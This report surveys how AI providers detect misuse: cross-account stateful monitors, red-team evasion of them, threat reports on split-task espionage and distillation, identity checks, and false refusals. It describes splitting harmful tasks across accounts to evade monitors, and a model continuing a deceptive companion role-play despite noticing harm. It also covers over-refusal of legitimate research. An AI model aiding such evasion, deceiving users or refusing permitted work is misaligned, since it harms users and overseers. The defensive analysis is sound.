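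The synthetic data adds further uncertainty. One model wrote every agent reply and tool result, and it was given the harmful goal when writing the harmful transcripts, so it may have left clues that real conversations lack. When the researchers hid the goal from the model, the monitor's performance barely changed, but they tested only 50 transcripts and one monitor. Language models also labelled where the harm windows for split requests open. When two different models labelled the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in 67.5% of cases, so some flags counted as early may be on time.

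### Pooling evidence across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a working monitor against people who could adapt to it. The monitor was designed for cyberattacks that a misuser splits across several accounts, so that no single account's history contains the whole task.

The monitor handles each request in four steps:

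1. An ordinary monitor gives the request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. It adds the request to a group of similar requests from any account.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or the group has gathered enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse.

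The last step is slow, but about 99% of requests never reach it. Brown and colleagues hid simulated campaigns among harmless conversations and compared this monitor with one that read each conversation separately:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
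| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Monitors that pooled evidence across requests caught more campaigns with a similar burden on harmless users, and caught them up to about 30% earlier. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests, so some misusers may have got useful answers before the first refusal.

False alarms would still be a problem in practice. Brown and colleagues give an example with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. Refusing 1.5% of the harmless ones would mean about 400 wrongful refusals, so most refusals would be wrong even if the monitor refused every harmful conversation. In real traffic, harmful conversations are probably far rarer than one in 100, and the researchers report that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

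Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user identities. They could read its scores and groupings, which a real attacker couldn't. They found that related requests could be split between neighbouring groups, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The developers changed the monitor to consult several groups at once, remove duplicates and put the most suspicious requests first.

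The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks. People looking for one reused variants of the same attempt across sessions and accounts, and the monitor flagged them more often as the variants accumulated. Revising a failed jailbreak can therefore leave evidence, if the provider keeps the failed attempts. Brown and colleagues don't report how often the red-teamers beat the final version, and they accept that a determined evader could still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

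*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far fewer false alarms with a monitor that uses no account information. They trained a small model to give similar embeddings to requests that serve the same harmful goal, even when the requests look very different. The monitor blocks a request if its embedding is close enough to any earlier request's. A second model recognises near-repeats of earlier requests and reuses the earlier decision, which protects harmless users who ask common questions.

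This monitor interrupted more than 76% of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. If there were one harmful task for every 10,000 harmless requests, it would interrupt at least one harmful task for about every 26 false alarms. That is much better than one in 1,050, although the two figures count different things and come from different tests. When the monitor needed three earlier matches instead of one before blocking, it interrupted 51% of tasks instead of 77%, and the misuser got more answers first. The harmful goals in the test were new to the monitor, but the same three language models had split the tasks for both training and testing, so a misuser who divided a task in another way might be harder to catch.

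Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten monitors in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* and found that none combined good protection with few wrongful blocks when a provider can't reliably link a misuser's accounts.

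## Provider reports of misuse that looked ordinary

AI companies can link accounts using evidence that the monitors in those tests never received, such as payment details, network addresses and warnings from other companies. Their threat reports describe how such evidence exposed misuse that looked ordinary when each request was viewed alone. These reports cover real misusers who adapt, which a fixed test set cannot do, but the companies choose which cases to report and hold most of the evidence.

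### Espionage presented as security testing

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an intelligence-gathering operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack the networks of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

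The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their software also split the attack into tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude as routine technical work. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and no copy had access to the wider plan.

The group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, and Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group could have drawn less attention by slowing down, but it would have lost much of the benefit of using AI. Speed is an imperfect signal of misuse, because honest security companies also run automated tests.

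Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems that give earlier warning. Anthropic gives no start date for the operation, so it is unknown how long it went undetected, but detection came too late to prevent the successful intrusions.

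### Job applications that matched a known fraud

Requests made for job fraud contain even fewer signs of misuse for a classifier to detect. OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) described accounts that the company had banned because people may have used them to get hired under false pretences. In June, OpenAI published another case study under the same title, about accounts used to produce application materials for IT, software engineering and other remote jobs around the world.

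Many honest people ask a language model for help with a job application. A fraudulent applicant lies about who they are, and the text of a good application doesn't show that.

Outside information helped fill the gap. The activity in the February case matched tactics that Microsoft and Google had attributed to a scheme potentially connected to North Korea, in which IT workers deceive employers. So OpenAI could compare its accounts with a fraud that others had already investigated. Similarly, reports with screenshots helped Google block cloaked phishing pages.

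A match with a published pattern doesn't prove fraud. OpenAI worded its findings cautiously, and it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities in either case. The method is also slow, because somebody has to discover and describe a scheme before a provider can look for it. Evaders can read the same description and change their behaviour.

### Harmless questions asked in bulk

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the practice is not itself illegal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method "widely used and legitimate". The company objects to competitors who copy its models covertly, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. Some of the accounts these competitors use also involve stolen payment cards or credentials,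 which is a separate offence.

A company that wants to copy a model asks it to do what it does well, such as writing code or analysing data. Unlike the split requests in the espionage case, which added up to an attack, these requests produce answers that are harmless even when combined. The provider objects to the use of those answers as training data.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It noticed large numbers of repetitive requests that concentrated on a few valuable skills. Other signals helped to identify who was responsible:

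- Accounts that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek shared payment methods and coordinated their timing.
- Moonshot used several types of account, which made the coordination harder to spot, but data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- The timing of MiniMax's requests matched its published product plans.

In some cases, other companies had also observed the same actors on their own platforms.

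Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but the campaign still involved more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The numbers had grown by September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July. For four campaigns, the published figures allow a rough estimate of how busy each account was:

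| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

The averages are too low if some accounts were active for only part of the period. Still, a limit on requests per account would probably have missed much of Moonshot's traffic, because many ordinary customers send more than six requests a day.

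According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude, presenting the answers as the work of its Kimi model, and keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. The customers had written the requests for their own purposes, so a classifier could label every one correctly and still miss the campaign, which showed only in the connection between the accounts.

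### What happened after the bans

During the largest campaign, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against all of them together. It also uses classifiers trained to detect distillation and can require suspicious users to verify their identity.

Anthropic also now has Claude give users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful as training data than the full version. In the terms of the spam-filtering game, this reduces the evader's gain without making evasion harder. It can work even against accounts Anthropic hasn't detected, though honest users who wanted the full reasoning lose it too.

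Stronger safeguards on one model can also send misusers elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills after the model's safeguards interfered. Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. Fable's safeguards succeeded in protecting Fable but did less to prevent misuse across the industry.

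The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory about distillation on 8 September 2026. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accused as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). According to the advisory, the companies spread requests across cloud providers and resellers, some of which removed identifying data, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

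MeriTalk reports that the agencies advised AI companies to improve their detection of unusual activity and share more information. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A customer who is openly refused can complain or go elsewhere.

### How the accused replied

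None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too, and accused Washington of applying a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry had already claimed in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

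The two sides agree that distillation is a normal technique. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the advisory recognises it as legitimate and useful. The agencies object to its scale and to unauthorised access that breaches the American companies' terms of use. Whether a request counts as misuse therefore depends partly on a contract, which a classifier can't infer from a question about data analysis.

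### A dating service that hid its chatbots

In another case from the September report, the harm depended on what people outside the conversation with the model knew. A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, but advertised the service as fully human. Users paid to keep talking after they used up an allowance. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, about 2.4 million messages and at least 25,000 people who had talked to the personas.

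The instructions to the model resembled those for an ordinary role-playing or companion service, which many adults use knowingly. Anthropic found that no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. In a few conversations, the model identified harm in its reasoning, such as when a user disclosed a serious illness, but it continued the role-play.

The studio also hid its apps' true behaviour from Apple's and Google's reviewers. Some features changed during a store review, and the operator could hide the redirection to outside payment services. The app stores could in principle counter this cloaking by comparing what reviewers see with what users see, but re-examining the conversations would not have helped Anthropic.

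The studio's developer documents did reveal how it evaded review. Most of its accounts belonged to reseller networks that providers already try to detect. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with Apple, Google and other AI companies. It doesn't report which signal first exposed the network or how long it had been running.

The studio used models from several companies for different jobs, including one that suggested replies to human workers and another that made profile pictures. Each company could see only part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. Even a provider that monitors every account perfectly may need information from other providers to recognise what its model is being used for.

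### Misusers who explained themselves

Some misusers made detection easier by having the model write documents that revealed their purpose. One user in Russia asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, requests that Anthropic describes as individually mundane. But the user also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

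OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar mistake. A group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Plenty of Americans sincerely hold this opinion, so the comments alone were poor evidence of a covert campaign. But the users also uploaded work reports that described their goals and how they planned to avoid detection on social media. OpenAI found the generated text on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake, and banned the ChatGPT accounts. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement.

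Such documents show purpose more clearly than any classifier score, but misusers could easily stop sharing them by writing their reports themselves or using another model. Replacing thousands of accounts, payment methods and network connections costs more, so links between accounts should remain useful for longer. The distillation campaigns show that wealthy organisations will still pay for this.

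### Which cases become public

Threat reports contain only misuse that a provider detected, so they can make conspicuous misuse seem much more common than it is. Suppose a provider faces 60 conspicuous operations and 40 quiet ones, and detects half of the conspicuous ones and 5% of the quiet ones. It would catch 30 conspicuous operations and two quiet ones. About 94% of the cases it could publish would be conspicuous, although quiet operations made up 40% of the total.

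The same bias affects how useful each signal appears. A provider that looks mainly for shared payment details will report many cases found that way, but its reports won't show how many misusers paid separately.

Providers then choose which detected cases to publish. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. The companies it accuses of distillation are also its competitors. OpenAI had a stake in its June report too, because one network had spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. WDBO noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public and that it published its report two days after a researcher announced their resignation over safety concerns. These interests are a reason not to treat the published cases as a fair sample, though they don't make the findings false.

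The reports also give little idea of how many innocent users the same methods would flag. Two details in Anthropic's September report suggest the number could be large. The company searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. In a separate case, it linked nine accounts to a group developing military software, and eight of those accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. Linking accounts can identify people who hide harmful work among harmless work, but it also brings a lot of legitimate activity under investigation.

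### What outsiders can check

Independent researchers criticised Anthropic's espionage report soon after it appeared. CyberScoop quoted Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who objected that the report described techniques that existing tools could already perform and left little room for outside validation. The report also lacked indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as an attacker's network addresses, that let others recognise the same attack. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that without these indicators, other organisations couldn't check whether the group had attacked them too.

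SC Media was more patient, noting that victims may need to finish their own investigations and that governments coordinate carefully before they blame anyone publicly. But until someone outside Anthropic confirms the details, the claims about the 30 targets and how much of the work the AI did rest on the company's own account.

Parts of Anthropic's September 2026 report are easier to check. For the dating network, it lists web domains, a network address and the names of apps. Outsiders can use these to investigate whether the service existed and who ran it, but not to verify the number of AI personas or the contents of the conversations, which only Anthropic and the operator could have recorded.

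Distillation is even harder to confirm, because the best evidence is in the providers' logs and the accused companies' training data. In July 2026, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Anthropic later attributed 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. If that is correct, it shows large-scale access, but not how much that access contributed to Kimi K3.

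Some evidence comes from outside the AI providers' reports. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). This supports the general claim but doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts or its account of how each company got access. Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its observation is useful but not fully independent.

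Providers also may not see misuse by people who have stopped using their services. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that within a year misusers would run models on their own computers. Many evidently still used hosted models in 2026, though one user in Anthropic's September report ran a private model alongside Claude. Anyone who had switched completely to private models would not appear in the report. If the number of published cases falls, misuse may have declined or moved to computers the providers can't monitor.

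## Identity checks, tiered access and the cost of false alarms

The evidence in threat reports usually emerges only after an account has begun to do harm. A provider can instead ask users who they are before giving them access to anything dangerous, which can help it tell apart two people who send the same request. Advertising platforms began checking identities years before AI companies did, and one of them has measured the effects.

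### Verifying advertisers

A customer needs only a user account to buy most advertisements on Facebook or Instagram. Opening an account takes an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta, which owns both platforms, doesn't check these details, a scammer whose account it bans can open another. Universal advertiser verification requires every advertiser to pass an identity check before the platform accepts its ads. The check doesn't depend on what an ad says or where it leads, so cloaking the page behind the ad doesn't help a scammer pass.

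Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90%. The crawling studies that counted cloaked ads on Google predate this policy, so they can't show whether it worked. Better evidence comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained and described in an investigation carried by Carrier Management (2025).

According to a 2022 analysis in those documents, 70% of Meta's newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta replied that it routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. Another analysis found that verified advertisers in Taiwan produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones. That is still a good deal, so a platform can't stop checking an advertiser's ads after verifying its identity.

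### Fewer scam ads in Taiwan, more elsewhere

In 2024 Taiwan told the large platforms to verify all their advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that ads for investment scams fell by 96% over a year and impersonation ads by 94%. But those figures cover only two kinds of scam, and Taiwan had also begun scanning Meta's ads with its own AI system and opened a portal where citizens could report fraud. Meta's figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of verification alone.

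Regulators can also overestimate a fall in scam ads if the platform knows how regulators search for them. In Japan, Meta's staff worked out which searches people were using to find scams in its public database of ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. Meta points out that this removed the ads from its platforms too. But afterwards, the searches that officials were likely to run returned far fewer scams than other searches might have.

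Verification in one country also moved scam ads to others. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same ads more often to users elsewhere. If, for example, verification stopped 290 of every 1,000 scam ad showings in Taiwan and the system moved all 290 to other countries, scam ads would fall by 29% in Taiwan but not at all worldwide. Reuters doesn't report what share actually moved, but Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way. Its staff concluded that verification would mostly relocate scams unless the company enforced it everywhere.

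Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that turning away those who remained unverified could cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue. On its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is about $7.9 billion, far more than the cost of the checks. Meta planned to announce universal verification in 2025 but then dropped the idea. Its spokesman called verification "not a silver bullet" and said that 70% of revenue now came from verified advertisers.

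In December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) named advertiser verification among the measures Meta could take against scam ads. The Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them.

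A scammer who can't pass the check could rent or steal the account of somebody who has. Reuters' figures don't show how common this is. By the cost-of-faking principle, verification deters scammers only if a verified account costs them more than they can earn before the platform bans it. A platform that bans slowly therefore weakens its own identity check. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that Meta has been slow to ban even advertisers it could recognise. Many of the ads, which promoted apps that make fake nude images of real people, came from repeat offenders who were easy to identify.

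### Access for security professionals

AI companies let anyone use their models, but people who verify their identity get fewer refusals on work that could help attackers as well as defenders. In May 2025, Anthropic was vetting these users by hand. OpenAI launched a programme with automated identity checks in February 2026 and soon added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

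Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now has three tiers. OpenAI has two, under the name Daybreak:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
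| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, reviewing code, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments, vulnerability research |

All of Anthropic's tiers include its most capable Mythos models, but lower tiers allow fewer kinds of work. OpenAI's Blue tier reduces refusals on some models, but the newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has the Red tier.

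An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must show evidence of its work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance. This last requirement comes closest to providing the information a classifier needs, since the same test is a crime without permission. But Anthropic takes the applicant's word that permission exists and doesn't ask the owner of each system.

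Approved users also accept more monitoring. Anthropic requires them to let it retain their data to look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. By default, its staff must also be able to review automated safety flags. Even for approved users, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, and OpenAI's reduced refusals stay off until someone turns them on.

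Neither company's programme page reports how many applicants the company rejects or how often approved users misuse their access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Meta's tests give a rough idea of how verification affects scam ads, but these pages contain no comparable figure for AI models.

### Stricter rules for biology

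Biologists have fewer ways to get access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts only organisations, and their research must fit their institution's mission. They must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours and name someone to watch for insider threats. They must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses their access in breach of the terms and a claim results, unless they are government bodies that can't legally agree to this. A university department with no legal staff may find this condition harder to accept than the identity check.

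OpenAI restricts its specialised life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to a smaller group, and its *Request access* describes a limited release to eligible institutions. When the model launched in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that applicants needed strong security controls as well as a legitimate research purpose.

Anthropic was stricter still when it launched Claude Fable 5, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology queries passed to the weaker model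 fell by about 85%.

Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now mostly get through. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked on Fable 5 because the same work can produce a medicine or a weapon. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company offers verified life-science professionals less restricted access to other models.

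### What a false alarm costs

A test set of harmless requests that sound dangerous can measure how often a system wrongly refuses, but not how much each refusal harms the user. A student who gets an answer from a weaker model may hardly notice, while a professional may lose a day's work.

Security researchers using Claude Code lost whole sessions in April 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). If the classifier had flagged something earlier in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start again. Remembering earlier requests helps a stateful monitor catch a harmful request that has been split into parts, but it can also make one false alarm block everything that follows.

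Biologists report similar trouble. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a researcher described refusals while debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. Another user complained in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that a model paused for extra checks at every turn of a conversation about diabetes and occasionally blocked harmless requests. People with complaints are more likely to post than people without, so these threads don't show how common such problems are. OpenAI acknowledges "high friction for some researchers" in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

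Anthropic's 85% means that 15 queries now go to the weaker model for every 100 that did before. Some of those 15 are correctly blocked, so the 85% isn't a false-positive rate either. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use material, but gives no figure for how much harmful biology it misses.

Verification can quickly undo some of the harm from false alarms. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Anthropic blocked in the morning and approved within three hours. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Approved users can still be blocked by mistake, and in an approval letter Anthropic (2026) offers them a form to report a specific block and have it reviewed.

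OpenAI gives rejected individuals less help. Its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it, according to its troubleshooting page. The company also removed some Daybreak Blue users' access because of an error in its verification process. It apologised but required them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

### Moving the threshold

A made-up example shows the tradeoff between missing misuse and blocking professionals. Suppose 10,000 security professionals and 100 misusers each send one request, and a classifier gives each request a suspicion score. Both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the misusers' average is two standard deviations higher. The classifier is fairly good, with an AUC of about 0.92.

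| Threshold | Professionals blocked (of 10,000) | Misusers missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 13 | 84 |
| Moderate | 228 | 50 |
| Strict | 1,587 | 16 |

Moving from lenient to moderate stops 34 more misusers and blocks 215 more professionals, about six for each misuser. Moving from moderate to strict stops another 34 misusers but blocks about 40 more professionals for each one. That might be justified if the misusers want a biological weapon, but very hard to justify if they want to send spam.

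Anthropic chose a threshold close to the strict end for biology because it considered the possible harm catastrophic. Meta was lenient with advertisers, banning them only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud, according to Fortune (2025). If its estimates were accurate, then for every 100 advertisers it rated 90% likely to be fraudulent, it avoided banning ten honest businesses but let 90 scammers continue.

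Meta charged suspected scammers higher rates instead, which Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham describe as a penalty meant to discourage them. But Meta also earned money from its missed detections, and the victims bore the losses. Meta says the documents give a selective view of its approach.

Identity checks let a provider use two thresholds at once. Suppose 8,000 of the professionals in the example verify themselves, and five of the misusers manage it too. The provider applies the lenient threshold to verified users and the strict one to everybody else:

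| Policy | Professionals blocked | Misusers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict for everybody | 1,587 | 16 |
| Lenient for verified users, strict for others | 328 | 19 |

Verification spares about 1,260 professionals from being blocked and lets through three more misusers. A single threshold that blocked 328 professionals would miss 44 misusers, so verification remains better than that threshold until about 40 of the 100 misusers can get verified. That limit assumes that all misusers do equal harm. If the ones who pass the check are also the most capable, as seems likely, the provider can tolerate fewer of them.

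### Who remains unverified

Of the 328 professionals still blocked in the example, 317 are unverified, although unverified professionals make up only a fifth of the profession. Independent researchers are likely to be among them. Neither company accepts applications from individuals for its higher tiers, so someone who works alone and writes exploits to test their own discoveries can't get the access that a large firm's testers have. OpenAI makes a few exceptions but doesn't take applications for them.

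The evidence that companies accept also favours people with an established record. AppSec Santa concluded from early approvals that approval depended on public work, such as published findings and conference talks. Skilled newcomers have no such work to show. One user in the forum thread on biology wrote that small university labs often can't get enterprise access and that many life scientists pay for personal accounts.

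Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI can't approve people outside the supported regions under its current identity checks. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which cost more relative to income in poorer countries. Defenders in these places could therefore have weaker tools than the criminals who attack them.

Anthropic's general models will review code and fix known bugs for anyone, so the companies can argue that ordinary work needs no special access. Anthropic also offers a route to Red Team Access for small testing firms without the usual accreditations, if they have been registered for a year and employ at least two certified testers. Neither option helps a lone researcher who needs the higher tier. A provider could help by accepting a reference from an organisation that has received the researcher's bug reports, since misusers would find that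 hard to fake.

In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, Cremieux objects to the broad filters themselves and argues that applying Fable 5's original rules to every new model would seriously harm research. Blocks later fell by 85%, which shows that many of them were avoidable, but not that Anthropic could have avoided them at launch without a delay.

### Privacy and borrowed accounts

Individuals who want Daybreak access go through a government ID check and a "know your customer" check of the kind banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The provider can then link a person's legal identity to the questions they ask for work. Security researchers' questions may include details of unfixed flaws, so the provider's records would be valuable to a thief.

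Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, extends the comparison with banks, which learn what is normal for a customer and investigate departures from it. A tester's normal work looks like an attack, so a provider that compares testers with ordinary users will keep flagging them. Comparing them with other testers would work better, but the provider would have to keep more of their data.

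Some of the privacy loss is avoidable. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible organisations store the retained data in cloud infrastructure they control. A provider could also have an outside service check identity documents and pass on only the result. The provider would still need some lasting identifier to stop a banned user from returning under another name.

Providers have more reason to protect a verified account than an ordinary one, because it is worth more to a thief. OpenAI's individual users must sign in with a physical key that nobody can copy, and Anthropic is phasing out long-lived access keys. These measures make theft harder but do less to stop a professional who knowingly lends out or misuses an account, so the companies still need classifiers and logs after checking a user's identity.

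### Models that need no account

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without proving who they are. Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic don't apply to these users, just as advertiser verification in Taiwan couldn't stop scammers from advertising elsewhere. DIGIT reported that Anthropic named Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, among those that could match Fable 5's findings in the Amazon bypass.

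A misuser who moves to a weaker model loses some capability, whereas a scam ad that moves from Taiwan to another country works as well as before. Identity checks are therefore worth most for tasks that only the restricted models can do. Once a freely available model can do a task equally well, identity checks for that task mainly burden honest users, and the provider should move it to the tier that anyone can use.
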